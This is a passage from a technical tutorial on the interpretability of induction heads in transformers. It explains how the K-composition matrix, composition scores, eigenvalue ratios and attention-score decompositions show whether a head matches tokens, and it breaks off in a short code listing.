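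The evidence for matching is a diagonal that dominates in many rows, because a single large diagonal entry can also occur in a head that doesn't match tokens. Suppose that every row of $M$, not only row "a", has a 6 in column "a" and zeros elsewhere. Row "a" is then the same as in the worked example, and the final "a" attends to "b" as before. But any other current token would also attend to "b", because positions after "a" get a high score regardless of the query. The two cases differ only in the other rows.

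It may not dominate in all of them. Wang and Sato use a construction from earlier work by Bietti and colleagues, which writes the later head's key matrix as a sum with one term per token:

$$W_K = \sum_k (W_E t_k)\,(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E t_k)^T.$$

Each term in the sum pairs a token's embedding with the version of it that the earlier head writes. If embeddings of different tokens are nearly orthogonal and $W_Q$ is the identity, the term for token $k$ puts a 1 at $M[k,k]$ and roughly 0 elsewhere. The sum includes only "trigger" tokens, which are always followed by the same token within a given sequence. For every other token, the entries in the row are nearly equal, so the K-composition term produces no match.

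### How large the diagonal has to be

A score of 5.4 was ample with five tokens. In a long text, many more positions share the attention, and even a score of 0 contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator of the softmax. Suppose one position scores $s$ and the other $n-1$ score 0. The attention on the matching position is

$$p = \frac{e^s}{e^s + (n-1)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \ln\!\left(\frac{(n-1)\,p}{1-p}\right).$$

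| Positions $n$ | Score for $p = 0.5$ | Score for $p = 0.9$ | Score for $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 2,048 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |

In the full 2,048-token context of the 2021 models, the match needs a score of about 9.8, or about 79 before dividing by 8, to receive 90% of the attention. If the earlier head puts only 0.9 of its attention on the previous position, the diagonal entry has to be about 10.9 to produce that score. The matrix from the worked example would give the match only about 10% of the attention here. Each doubling of the context length raises the required score by only $\ln 2$, about 0.7.

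A lower score is enough when the current token has occurred several times before. If "a" has occurred ten times, for example, a score of 7.5 gives the ten tokens that followed it a combined 90% of the attention in a context of 2,048 tokens.

A match needs a higher score when the head has a resting position, such as the start token in the 2021 models. To hold 90% of the attention when there is no match, the start token needs a score about 9.8 above the rest. A match then has to score about 12.1 above the rest to take 90% of the attention. These figures help in judging whether a diagonal entry is large enough to matter, but none of them is a threshold for calling a head an induction head, since a weaker match can still change the prediction.

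### How rank 64 can be enough for 50,000 tokens

The rank limit of 64 rules out an identity matrix but not a dominant diagonal, which only requires each diagonal entry to exceed every other entry in its row individually. Strict diagonal dominance is a stronger condition, which requires the absolute value of each diagonal entry to exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank* (Alon, 2009) starts from the standard fact that a strictly diagonally dominant matrix has full rank. $M$ can't meet this stronger condition even for 65 tokens, because any 65 by 65 submatrix of $M$ has rank at most 64.

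The low rank does limit how small the other entries can be. Suppose that every diagonal entry is positive, and divide each row by its diagonal entry, which doesn't change the rank. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the trace is now $N$. The trace of a matrix of rank $r$ is at most $\sqrt{r}$ times its Frobenius norm, so the squared entries must add up to at least $N^2/r$. The diagonal accounts for only $N$ of that sum, and the remaining $N(N-1)$ entries have to supply the rest:

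$$\text{average squared off-diagonal entry} \;\ge\; \frac{N/r - 1}{N-1} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{r}.$$

Alon proves a version of this for symmetric matrices, using eigenvalues. Using singular values instead gives the same result without requiring symmetry. For a matrix of rank 64, the off-diagonal entries must have a root-mean-square size at least about 1/8 that of the diagonal entries.

Random unit vectors come very close to this limit, since their overlaps in 64 dimensions are typically about 1/8 in size. With 50,000 tokens, the largest overlap between a given token and any other token is about 0.5. The largest among all 1.25 billion pairs is about 0.67, well below the 1 on the diagonal.

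*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) uses the same idea with random lists of +1s and −1s. The dot product of a list of length $d$ with itself is $d$, while the dot product of two different lists is typically about $\sqrt{d}$ in size. A length proportional to $\log N$ is therefore enough to separate $N$ tokens. Alon's main theorem shows that logarithmic growth is also necessary. If the diagonal is 1 and no other entry exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, the rank must be at least proportional to $\log N / (\varepsilon^2 \log(1/\varepsilon))$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, squaring the vocabulary size only about doubles the rank required.

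The gap must also be large enough for the match to get most of the attention after the softmax. With sign lists of length 64, a match gives a dot product of 64, which becomes a score of 8 after scaling. The non-matching scores spread around 0 with a typical size of 1. Exponentiation magnifies the positive ones more than it shrinks the negative ones, so together they get more attention than if they were all 0. At 2,048 positions, the match would get about 47%. Making the query weights about a third larger raises its score to 10.7 and its attention to 90%. If all other scores were 0, a score of 9.8 would be enough to reach 90%, so the noise from representing 50,000 tokens in 64 dimensions raises the required score by about one.

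Matching a token with itself is an unusually easy pattern for a narrow head. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) proves that a head narrower than the sequence can't produce every possible attention pattern. Adler considers only patterns in which each token attends to one assigned partner, and finds that arbitrary assignments require a large total key width when there are many more tokens than embedding dimensions. In experiments with small vocabularies, the required width was about $1.19\, N \log N / d_{\text{model}}$. If this held for 50,000 tokens and an embedding width of 768, the total would be about 840 dimensions, more than the combined key width of all 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

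Matching each token with itself requires the weights to store much less, because one rule covers every token. The later head's $W_Q$ projects the current token's embedding to 64 dimensions. If $W_K W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ applies the same projection to the token that the earlier head read, equal tokens give equal vectors. The weights then don't have to store a separate partner for each token, as they would if each token were matched with an arbitrary other one.

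### What the off-diagonal entries mean

The random vectors above spread their overlaps without any pattern. Trained embeddings do have a pattern, and the matrix inherits it. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, treat the product $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ as a multiple of the identity plus noise, $\lambda I + \text{noise}$. Ignoring the noise,

$$M[a,b] \approx \lambda\, (W_E t_a)^T (W_E t_b),$$

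so the entry for two tokens is proportional to the dot product of their embeddings. With narrow heads, the approximation can hold only within a subspace of the residual stream, but the consequence is the same. Tokens with similar embeddings score almost as highly as identical ones.

A large off-diagonal entry is therefore an approximate match, which is often useful because a tokenizer can give one word several tokens. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the start of a word, so " Mrs" in the middle of a sentence and "Mrs" at the start of a paragraph can be different tokens. If row " Mrs" has a large entry in column "Mrs", the head can match the current " Mrs" with an earlier "Mrs". Capitalization can also give one word several tokens. To test whether an OV matrix copies, Elhage and colleagues suggest counting a token as copied if it is among the few tokens the matrix increases most, which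 allows for variants that differ in capitalization or a space.

If the earlier "a" in the example were a capital, giving "d A b c a", and $M[a,A]$ were 4, position 3 would score 3.6 instead of 5.4, and "b" would still get about 87% of the attention. If a text contained both an exact match and an approximate one like this, the position after the exact match would get about six times as much attention as the position after the approximate one, because their scores differ by 1.8.

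A head that compares fewer dimensions treats more tokens as the same. One of the hand-built heads in the exercises from the Transformer Circuits Thread has four-dimensional queries and keys, which hold the leading principal components of the token embeddings (the directions along which the embeddings vary most). Two tokens that agree in those four directions have the same queries and keys in this head, even if their embeddings differ in other directions. With 64 dimensions the comparison is finer, but anything the projection discards still can't affect the score.

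The entries depend on the embeddings' lengths as well as their directions. Suppose "a" has an embedding of length 1 and "b" one of length 2, at an angle whose cosine is 0.6. If $\lambda$ is 1, then $M[a,a]$ is 1 but $M[a,b]$ is 1.2, so the diagonal doesn't dominate row "a" even though the weights between the embeddings are the identity. Layer normalization reduces this effect because it brings the embeddings to similar lengths before the earlier head reads them. Elhage and colleagues point out that we can apply the first layer's normalization directly to the columns of $W_E$. In the example, this lowers $M[a,b]$ to 0.6 of the diagonal entry.

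Song and colleagues also ran a behavioural test of approximate matching, which they call fuzzy copying. The model sees a list of lower-case words, then the same words in capitals, and has to continue the list. For example, "bear snake fox poppy plate BEAR SNAKE FOX POPPY" should be followed by "PLATE". In Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes, accuracy fell consistently as the researchers removed more induction heads. The heads therefore contribute to approximate repetition, but the experiment doesn't show that the off-diagonal entries of $M$ are responsible. In a model with many layers, earlier layers may have made "POPPY" and "poppy" similar before an induction head compares them.

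A large off-diagonal entry can also result from the low rank alone. Among the random vectors, each token has a nearest neighbour with an overlap of about 0.5, although no two tokens are related. If the highest entries in a row belong to variants or near-synonyms of the row's token, approximate matching is a reasonable interpretation. If they belong to unrelated tokens, they may be interference that does little harm because those tokens rarely appear in the same text.

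## How are the two heads chosen, and how is the diagonal measured?

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of one first-layer head and one second-layer head, and each pair has its own $M$. We can pick a pair by looking at where the heads attend or by measuring how strongly their weights connect.

Song and colleagues pick heads by their attention patterns. They run a model on 100 sequences, each a block of 25 random tokens followed by a copy of the same block. A head's previous-token score is the average attention that a position gives to the position before it. Its induction score is the average attention that a token in the second block gives to the token after its first occurrence, which is 24 positions back. They classify the heads with the highest previous-token scores as previous-token heads, and those with the highest induction scores as induction heads.

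This method doesn't use the weights, so a dominant diagonal found afterwards is separate evidence about the mechanism. If we instead computed all 144 matrices and kept the one with the strongest diagonal, we would be selecting for the property we wanted to test. But two heads can both score highly with this method even if the later one doesn't use the earlier one's output. A composition score is meant to detect whether it does.

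### The K-composition score

Elhage and colleagues measure K-composition between two heads by

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \rVert_F}.$$

The numerator is large when the earlier head writes in directions that the later head's keys read. Dividing by the two norms removes the effect of the weights' overall size, so doubling $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ doesn't change the score. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}$, and V-composition uses the later head's OV matrix instead of $W_{QK}$.

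The score lies between 0 and 1, but even a strong connection can score far below 1. If the earlier head writes in exactly the 64 directions that the later head's keys read, all with equal strength, the score is only $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. To reach 1, each matrix would have to use a single direction, and the two directions would have to coincide. Unrelated heads typically score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has on average 1/768 of its squared length along any other given direction. Elhage and colleagues subtract a baseline of this kind, which they estimate from random matrices of the same shapes.

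*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) plots the score over the course of training for pairs of first-layer and second-layer heads. In the later stages, the heads that become induction heads lose K-composition with first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads.

### The error in the 2021 diagram

The 2021 paper included a diagram meant to show composition scores for one two-layer model, but Elhage and colleagues later found that its numbers weren't composition scores. The diagram appeared to show significant K-composition with a single first-layer head, the previous-token head, and no significant Q- or V-composition.

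They had written a library to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. Before taking the norm, it moved factors from one end of the product to the other, which generally changes the Frobenius norm. For K-composition, the intended quantity was

$$\lVert W_Q^T\, W_K\, W_O^{\text{prev}}\, W_V^{\text{prev}} \rVert_F,$$

and the library computed one of these two instead:

$$\lVert W_K\, W_O^{\text{prev}}\, W_V^{\text{prev}}\, W_Q^T \rVert_F \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lVert W_V^{\text{prev}}\, W_Q^T\, W_K\, W_O^{\text{prev}} \rVert_F.$$

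In the intended product, $W_Q^T$ and $W_V^{\text{prev}}$ are at opposite ends. In the other two products they are adjacent, and $W_V^{\text{prev}} W_Q^T$ is large only if the earlier head reads from the same directions of the residual stream as the later head's query. The mistaken quantity therefore required the later head's keys to read what the earlier head wrote, and also required the later head's query to depend on the same kind of information that the earlier head read.

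An induction head meets both conditions because it compares the identities of two tokens. Other kinds of K-composition may not meet them. For example, an earlier head might pass on whether a token is a punctuation mark, and a later head might use this in its keys while its own query reads only directions unrelated to punctuation. The true composition score could then be high, but the mistaken quantity would be zero. This is why the faulty diagram showed the induction heads clearly and little else.

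In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. For those two heads, the $M$ built from the previous-token head covers only part of what the first layer adds to their keys. The other first-layer head has its own $M$, and its effect is less precise. If it spread its attention equally over the three preceding tokens, a diagonal entry of 6 would add 2 to the score of each of the three positions after an earlier copy, instead of adding 6 to the first position alone.

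### Why a high score doesn't imply a diagonal

The composition score depends only on norms, so reversing the sign of $W_Q$ doesn't change it. But the reversal changes $M$ to $-M$. If this term made the head attend to tokens that follow earlier copies of the current token, it now makes the head avoid them.

The score doesn't determine the pattern of entries in $M$ either. If $U$ is any rotation of the 768-dimensional residual stream, we can replace $W_{QK}$ with $U W_{QK}$ without changing either norm in which it appears. $M$ then becomes $W_E^T U W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E$, which compares the current token's embedding with a rotated version of the earlier contribution. This can remove a dominant diagonal from $M$ while leaving the score unchanged. The score also doesn't depend on the embeddings, so a high value can come from directions that carry little information about which token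 is present.

Elhage and colleagues picked out the induction heads partly because of their high K-composition, then offered the K-composition term as evidence of matching. This might look circular, but they reply that a large K-composition does not imply the positive eigenvalues they found.

The correction weakens this reply a little. The mistaken quantity is the norm of a matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$, and the sum of the squared magnitudes of a matrix's eigenvalues is at most its squared Frobenius norm. Selecting pairs by this quantity therefore favours pairs that could have large eigenvalues. But it doesn't favour positive eigenvalues over negative ones, so the reply still holds for their sign.

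### Refinements of the score

A few strong directions can dominate the composition score. Suppose each of the two matrices has one singular value of 10 and 63 singular values of 1, and only the strongest directions line up. The score is then $100/163$, or 0.61, nearly five times the score of two heads that share all 64 directions equally.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, make this criticism and add that the score depends on how the weights are represented. If we transform everything that heads write to the residual stream and undo the transformation wherever heads read from it, the product $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ stays the same, but the norms in the denominator generally change. For example, the weight preprocessing in TransformerLens changes the scores substantially.

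Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the strength of each direction and measures only how much two subspaces overlap. For K-composition, these are the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head writes to and the one that the later head's keys read from. The score is 64 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space score about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using this random baseline as a significance test, because scores from real weights vary more than scores from random subspaces, even for the type of pairing that is closest to random.

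In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel was large for the top two previous-token heads when each was paired with the top induction head. It was small for all other pairs, including those with the second-ranked induction head. The composition score was large for only one of the two pairs with a large projection kernel, and many unrelated pairs also scored relatively high. In GPT-2 Small, the two measures rank pairs similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for K-composition. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation is −0.11, so their rankings differ for the pairs that someone looking for a circuit would examine first.

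In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) started with pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 Small and found that their composition scores weren't reliably higher than those of random pairs. They therefore used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of components that each read one direction and write one direction, and computed a score for each component.

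This worked well for Q-composition. On prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small has a head that copies a name to the output, and earlier heads that stop it from copying "John". In one of these earlier heads, a single component out of 64 scored five standard deviations above the average. Removing the top component from one such head usually reduced the copying head's preference for "Mary" by 7–14%. V-composition also had outlier components. But when Merullo and colleagues examined the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, no component stood out.

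We would expect this negative result if the induction head matches tokens. One direction can encode which of two names to avoid, but telling 50,000 tokens apart takes many directions. Measuring how much whole subspaces overlap therefore suits this case better than searching for one dominant component. In GPT-2 Small, Yamagiwa and colleagues find large overlaps between previous-token heads and induction heads. They also find them between many later heads' keys and the output of a head that mostly attends to its own position, so we still have to check the earlier head's attention pattern.

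Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the singular directions of $W_{QK}$ to analyze a run of the model. For one head attending from one position to another, they split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and project each output onto each direction. They then remove these pieces, the most influential first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. They measure a piece's influence by its effect on the attention weight, whereas an earlier version of the method used its effect on the score before the softmax. The method changed because a piece that raises every position's score equally doesn't affect where the head attends. For the task with "John" and "Mary" in GPT-2 Small, the average number of connections in the traced circuit fell from 639 to 154, partly because of this change. Each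 result holds for only one text.

### The trace and the eigenvalues

Once we have a pair of heads, we summarize the 50,000 diagonal entries and compare them with the 2.5 billion off-diagonal ones. The simplest summary is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, but it ignores the rest of the matrix. If every entry of $M$ is 1, the trace is 50,000 even though the head scores matching tokens no higher than others. A few very large diagonal entries can also make the trace positive when thousands of others are negative.

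The eigenvalue-positivity ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $M$. It is 1 if they are all positive and −1 if they are all negative. Some may be complex, but these come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. The numerator is the trace, so the ratio compares the trace with the largest value it could have for eigenvalues of those sizes. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. For a 64 by 64 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, the ratio is typically within a few hundredths of zero, so a value near 1 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

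Elhage and colleagues use this ratio to measure both copying in OV matrices and matching in the K-composition term, though they acknowledge that it's an imperfect measure of both. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix maps some weighted combination of tokens to a positive multiple of itself. That combination might be one word with its different capitalizations, but it might also be all plural nouns. If the matrix had a 1 wherever both tokens were plural nouns or neither was, and a 0 everywhere else, the ratio would be 1. The head would match plurals with plurals, but it couldn't find the earlier occurrence of a particular word.

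The ratio can also be 1 when a diagonal entry is negative. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "a" and "b", and the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its trace is 4 and its determinant is 3, so its eigenvalues are 1 and 3 and the ratio is 1. Yet the entry for "a" with itself is −1, so "a" repels itself. This can happen because the eigenvectors, $(2, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$, aren't perpendicular. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so if its eigenvalues are all positive, none of its diagonal entries can be negative.

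### Centring the rows

The negative entry matters less for attention than it seems to, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In row "a" of this matrix, −1 is 3 larger than −4, so when the current token is "a", a position after "a" gets $e^3$, or about 20, times as much attention as a position after "b".

Adding a constant $c$ to every entry in row "a" leaves attention unchanged even if the earlier head spreads its own attention. Because that head's attention weights add up to one, the K-composition term at key position $j$ becomes

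$$\sum_{m \le j} A_{jm}\,\bigl(M[a, t_m] + c\bigr) = \sum_{m \le j} A_{jm}\, M[a, t_m] + c.$$

Every key position gains the same $c$, so we can centre each row by subtracting its mean. In the factored form, we subtract the average column of $R$ from every column, which takes little compute and keeps the rank at 64 or below.

Adding a constant to a column changes attention because it favours positions after one particular token, whatever the current token is. Subtracting column means would hide this effect.

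In the two-token example, centring the rows gives $(1.5, -1.5)$ and $(-1.5, 1.5)$, so each token clearly matches itself. Adding −2.5 to the first row and 3.5 to the second recovers the original matrix. Adding the same constants to the columns instead gives its transpose, with rows $(-1, 2)$ and $(-4, 5)$. The eigenvalues are still 1 and 3, but the larger entry in row "a" is now for "b", so a head with this matrix attends to positions after "b" whatever the current token is. The transpose is therefore a true counterexample for attention, because "a" doesn't match itself even though all the eigenvalues are positive.

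The ratio can also mislead in the other direction. Subtracting 10 from the second row of the centred matrix gives $(1.5, -1.5)$ and $(-11.5, -8.5)$. This leaves attention unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 3 and −10 and the ratio becomes −0.54. We should therefore centre the rows before computing either the trace or the ratio. Subtracting each row's plain mean over the vocabulary is simplest, but a mean weighted by token frequency is closer to what a match competes with in real text.

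### Comparing the diagonal with the rest of its row

The top-entry share is the fraction of rows whose largest entry is on the diagonal. Song and colleagues use a version of it called the "token matching ratio". The share would be about 1 in 50,000 by chance. It corresponds directly to the definition of a dominant diagonal, and adding a constant to a row doesn't change it. But it doesn't measure how far the diagonal entry exceeds the others, so a row where the margin is 0.001 counts as much as one where it is 10.

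The share can also be too strict. If " Mrs" scores slightly higher with "Mrs" than with itself, the row counts as a failure even though the head is making a useful approximate match. Each diagonal entry is also compared with entries for the whole vocabulary, whereas in use the head can attend only to tokens in the text. Suppose a token's own entry is the tenth largest in its row, and a text contains 2,000 other tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. There is about a 69% chance that the text contains none of the nine higher-scoring tokens. The chance is probably lower in real text, because related tokens tend to occur together. Reporting the share of rows whose diagonal entry is among the ten largest, alongside the strict share, shows how many failures are near misses.

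The last measure compares the diagonal with the spread of the other entries. For each token, we take

$$z_a = \frac{M[a,a] - \text{mean of row } a}{\text{standard deviation of row } a}$$

and average over all rows. Song and colleagues define a similar "diagonal score" with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole matrix, and apply it to $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ instead of $M$. That matrix is much smaller, but its rows and columns are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no meaning of their own. The score is still meaningful, because when the average entry is close to zero it is approximately the trace divided by the Frobenius norm, and rotating the coordinates changes neither. For a matrix of rank 64 it can't exceed about 8.

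In a row of 50,000 entries, many can be higher than the diagonal entry even when the average $z_a$ is 3. If the other entries follow a normal distribution, about 67 of them are higher than a diagonal entry three standard deviations above the mean, and one or two are higher than a diagonal entry four standard deviations above it.

The table gives all four measures for the two-token matrices. With only two entries in a row, $z_a$ can only be 1 or −1.

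| Rows of the matrix | Attention from "a": after "a" against after "b" | Trace | Positivity ratio | Top-entry share | Average $z_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −1.5), (−1.5, 1.5) | 20 to 1 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| (−1, −4), (2, 5) | 20 to 1 | 4 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| (1.5, −1.5), (−11.5, −8.5) | 20 to 1 | −7 | −0.54 | 100% | 1 |
| (−1, 2), (−4, 5) | 1 to 20 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

The first three matrices produce identical attention. Only the top-entry share and the average $z_a$ are the same for all three, and both differ for the fourth.

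Of the four measures, only the trace depends on the overall size of $M$. If we divided every entry by 1,000, the other three wouldn't change, but the K-composition term would have almost no effect on attention. We therefore also need the margin (the diagonal entry minus the row mean), divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ to put it in the units of the softmax's inputs. Averaging over rows also gives a token that almost never occurs the same weight as "the", which we can correct by weighting rows by token frequency.

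### Heat maps of a few tokens

A common way to present such a matrix is a heat map of perhaps 20 chosen tokens, with a bright diagonal. The heat map shows only 400 of the 2.5 billion entries, and compares each diagonal entry with only 19 others in its row. Suppose again that the other entries in a row follow a normal distribution, and that the diagonal entry is three standard deviations above their mean. If the 19 other tokens are random, the diagonal entry is the largest in about 97% of rows, so the heat map looks nearly perfect even though about 67 tokens in the full vocabulary score higher. At two standard deviations, it is still the largest in about 65% of rows, while more than 1,100 tokens in the vocabulary score higher.

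Choosing the tokens by hand makes this worse. Someone who picks "cat", "seven" and "run" leaves out " cat", "Cat" and "cats", which are the tokens most likely to score as high as "cat" itself. Using a single colour scale for the whole map can also mislead, because it encourages readers to compare entries from different rows. In the matrix with rows $(-1, -4)$ and $(2, 5)$, the off-diagonal 2 looks brighter than the diagonal −1, although each diagonal entry is 3 higher than the other entry in its row.

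A more reliable way to display the matrix is to sample tokens at random, centre their rows, and list the highest entries in each row from the entire vocabulary, along with the rank of the diagonal entry. Elhage and colleagues similarly published lists of the largest matrix entries for their one-layer models alongside the examples they had selected.

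## How are the direct-path and other-head terms separated from the diagonal?

In a model with 12 first-layer heads, the diagonal of $M$ belongs to one of 169 terms in the attention score. The other 168 can strengthen its effect, cancel it or draw attention to other positions. We find out which happens by writing out the whole score and measuring each term in a running model.

### The whole score

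The 169 terms pair each of the 13 parts of the query position's vector (the embedding and 12 head outputs) with each of the 13 parts at the key position. Let $g$ stand for a first-layer head whose output enters the query, and $h$ for one whose output enters the key. Counting only token content, and leaving positional terms aside, the score is

$$s_{ij} = D[t_i, t_j] + \sum_{h,m} A^h_{jm}\, M_h[t_i, t_m] + \sum_{g,l} A^g_{il}\, N_g[t_l, t_j] + \sum_{g,h,l,m} A^g_{il}\, A^h_{jm}\, P_{gh}[t_l, t_m].$$

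| Matrix | Formula | Number | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ | 1 | the current token with the token at the key position |
| $M_h$ | $W_E^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^h W_E$ | 12 | the current token with the tokens that $h$ read from the key position |
| $N_g$ | $W_E^T (W_{OV}^g)^T W_{QK} W_E$ | 12 | the tokens that $g$ read from the query position with the token at the key position |
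| $P_{gh}$ | $W_E^T (W_{OV}^g)^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^h W_E$ | 144 | the tokens that $g$ read from the query position with the tokens that $h$ read from the key position |

All of these terms are token-by-token matrices of rank at most 64, so the methods for computing with $M$ in factored form work for them too. $M$ is $M_h$ when $h$ is the previous-token head.

### Where a diagonal in each matrix sends attention

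Any of these matrices can have a dominant diagonal, but most such diagonals don't help with induction. Suppose a term compares the token $u$ positions before the query with the token $v$ positions before the key. If the text repeats an earlier passage, a positive diagonal raises the score at the position $v-u$ places after the earlier occurrence of the current token. An induction head has to attend to the position right after that occurrence, so $v$ must equal $u+1$.

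In the sequence "x a b c x a", with the query at the final "a", this gives:

| Token from the query side | Token from the key side | Matrix | Attention in the first passage goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| current ("a") | at the key position | $D$ | "a" |
| current ("a") | one back | $M$ | "b" |
| current ("a") | two back | another $M_h$ | "c" |
| preceding ("x") | at the key position | $N_g$ | "x" |
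| preceding ("x") | one back | $P_{gh}$ with $h = g$ | "a" |
| preceding ("x") | two back | $P_{gh}$ with $h \neq g$ | "b" |

Two of the six rows lead to "b". A head with both of these terms gives a higher score to a token that followed "x a" than to one that followed "a" alone.

The post *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tests a two-layer attention-only model for this ability, using random tokens in the pattern "A X B … C X D … A X". The $M$ term scores "B" and "D" equally because both follow "X", yet the model gave "B" a probability of 6.5% and "D" only 1.3%. The model's first layer contains a previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens, most strongly on the token two back. The post's hypothesis is that the induction head's query and keys both use what these two heads write.

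The preference weakened as the token that distinguishes the two passages moved further back. When that token was one position before the final token, the model's logit (its raw output score) for "B" was 2.65 higher than for "D". The gap was 1.37 at two positions, 0.32 at three, and −0.14 at four. At four positions, the key at "B" has to include information from five positions back, which is at the limit of the averaging head's reach.

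The post tested which heads were responsible by changing the last "A" to "C" and then restoring the output of one head at a time. Both first-layer heads mattered when the distinguishing token was one position back, but the averaging head mattered most when it was further back. The changed token comes after "B" and "D", so the keys at those two positions are the same in both runs. The experiment therefore supports the part of the hypothesis about the query, but the evidence for the part about the keys comes from the attention patterns.

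An averaging head also loses the order of the tokens it reads. When "Y A X" appeared after a text containing "A Y X B", the model still gave "B" a logit 5.61 higher than that of the other token that had followed "X". Matching through this head is therefore more like matching a small set of recent tokens than an exact phrase.

### The direct-path matrix D

$D$ involves no first-layer head. A positive diagonal in $D$ draws attention to earlier copies of the current token, which are one position too early for induction. It also draws attention to the query position, which always holds the current token.

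In the five-token example "d a b c a", positions 2 and 5 hold "a". They scored 0.6, while "b" scored 5.4. A constant diagonal in $D$ adds to the score at positions 2 and 5 only:

| Diagonal of $D$ | Score of each "a" | Attention to "b" | Attention to both copies of "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 97.5% | 1.6% |
| +3 | 3.6 | 75% | 25% |
| −3 | −2.4 | 99% | 0.1% |

The gain from −3 is small here because the copies of "a" already received little attention, but it is much larger when the previous-token head is poor. When each position split its first-layer attention equally between itself and the previous one, "b" and both copies of "a" tied at a score of 3. A $D$ diagonal of −3 lowers both copies to 0 and raises "b" from 32% of the attention to 83%. A negative diagonal in $D$ can therefore make up for a first-layer head that attends too much to its own position.

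We can work out how large a positive diagonal the head can tolerate. Let the earlier head put a share $p$ of its attention on the previous position and $q$ on its own, and let the diagonals of $M$ and $D$ exceed the rest of their rows by $\mu$ and $\delta$. The successor then gains $p\mu$ and a copy of the current token gains $q\mu + \delta$, so the successor scores higher as long as

$$\delta < (p - q)\,\mu.$$

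In the example, $p$ is 0.9, $q$ is 0.1 and $\mu$ is 6, so the limit is 4.8. At exactly 4.8, "b" and the two copies of "a" each get about a third of the attention. A positive $D$ diagonal is therefore compatible with induction, as long as it is well below the diagonal of $M$.

$M$ and $D$ share the factor $L = (W_Q W_E)^T$, which holds one query per token. We wrote $M$ as $LR$, and $D$ is $L\,(W_K W_E)$. They differ only in that $M$ applies the earlier head's OV matrix to the token's embedding before applying the later head's key matrix. If that OV matrix were the identity, $D$ and $M$ would be equal. With a diagonal of 6 in both, each copy of "a" in the example would score 6.6, and "b" would get only 13% of the attention.

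This affects the toy induction head that uses an identity matrix for matching. Taylor notes that the K-composition term is only one term in the expansion and the weights have to suppress the others. For example, the earlier head can write the preceding token in directions that the embeddings hardly use, and the later head's keys can read only those directions. $M$ can then have a strong diagonal while $D$ is close to zero. Wide models usually have room for this, as Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings in such models are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions.

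The off-diagonal entries of $D$ affect attention too. A large $D[a,b]$ makes the head attend to "b" whenever the current token is "a", whether or not "b" followed "a" earlier in the text. If "b" often follows "a" in ordinary language, this helps an induction head on most texts. A column of $D$ that is high in every row raises attention to one token regardless of the query, which is one way to make the head attend to the start token by default.

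### Splitting the score of a running model

We can't tell from the matrices alone how large each term is when the model runs, because three of the four kinds also depend on first-layer attention patterns. We measure the sizes by running the model on repeated random tokens, where we know which position the induction head should attend to and associations between particular words average out.

1. Save the 13 parts of the residual stream at every position. If the model uses layer normalization, subtract each part's own mean and divide by the scale that the model computed for the whole vector. With the scale held fixed, the normalized parts still add up to the normalized whole.
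2. Multiply each part by $W_Q$ to get 13 partial queries, and by $W_K$ to get 13 partial keys.
3. Take the dot product of every partial query with every partial key, for every pair of positions, and divide by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.
4. Add up the 169 results and compare the sum with the model's own scores before the softmax.
5. Rank the terms by how much they vary across the key positions.
6. Remove chosen terms, apply the mask and the softmax again, and compare the attention on the correct position.

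The first four steps take a few lines of code, with `n` for the number of positions:

```
parts = [embedding] + head_outputs          # 13 arrays, n x 768
parts = [normalize(x, saved_scale) for x in parts]

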